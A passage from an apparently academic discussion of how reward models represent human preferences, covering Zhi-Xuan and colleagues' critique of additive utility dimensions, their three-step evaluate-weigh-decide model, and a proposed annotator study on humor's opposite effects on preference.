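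The two sides are closest on splitting a score into named dimensions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favor of treating a utility function as a sum of separate evaluations, such as helpfulness and aesthetic quality. But they object that such a sum assumes people can always trade one value against another and gives no reasons for the trade. They also doubt that an evaluation is always an observable feature of a text. A research paper's novelty depends on what others have already published, and an answer's helpfulness depends on the user's goals. A direction in an answer's embedding may contain little of this information.

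They propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs the values against one another where she can, and finally decides. On this account, a Reddit user and an HH-RLHF annotator could agree about which answer is funnier but give humor a different weight because they are choosing for different purposes. The dimension would mean the same thing to both, and the change of sign would come from the weighing step.

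Researchers could test part of this account by asking annotators which answer in each pair they would rather receive and which one a good assistant should give. If "humor" makes an answer more likely to be chosen on the first question and less likely on the second, a reward model trained on either set of choices would misrepresent the other.
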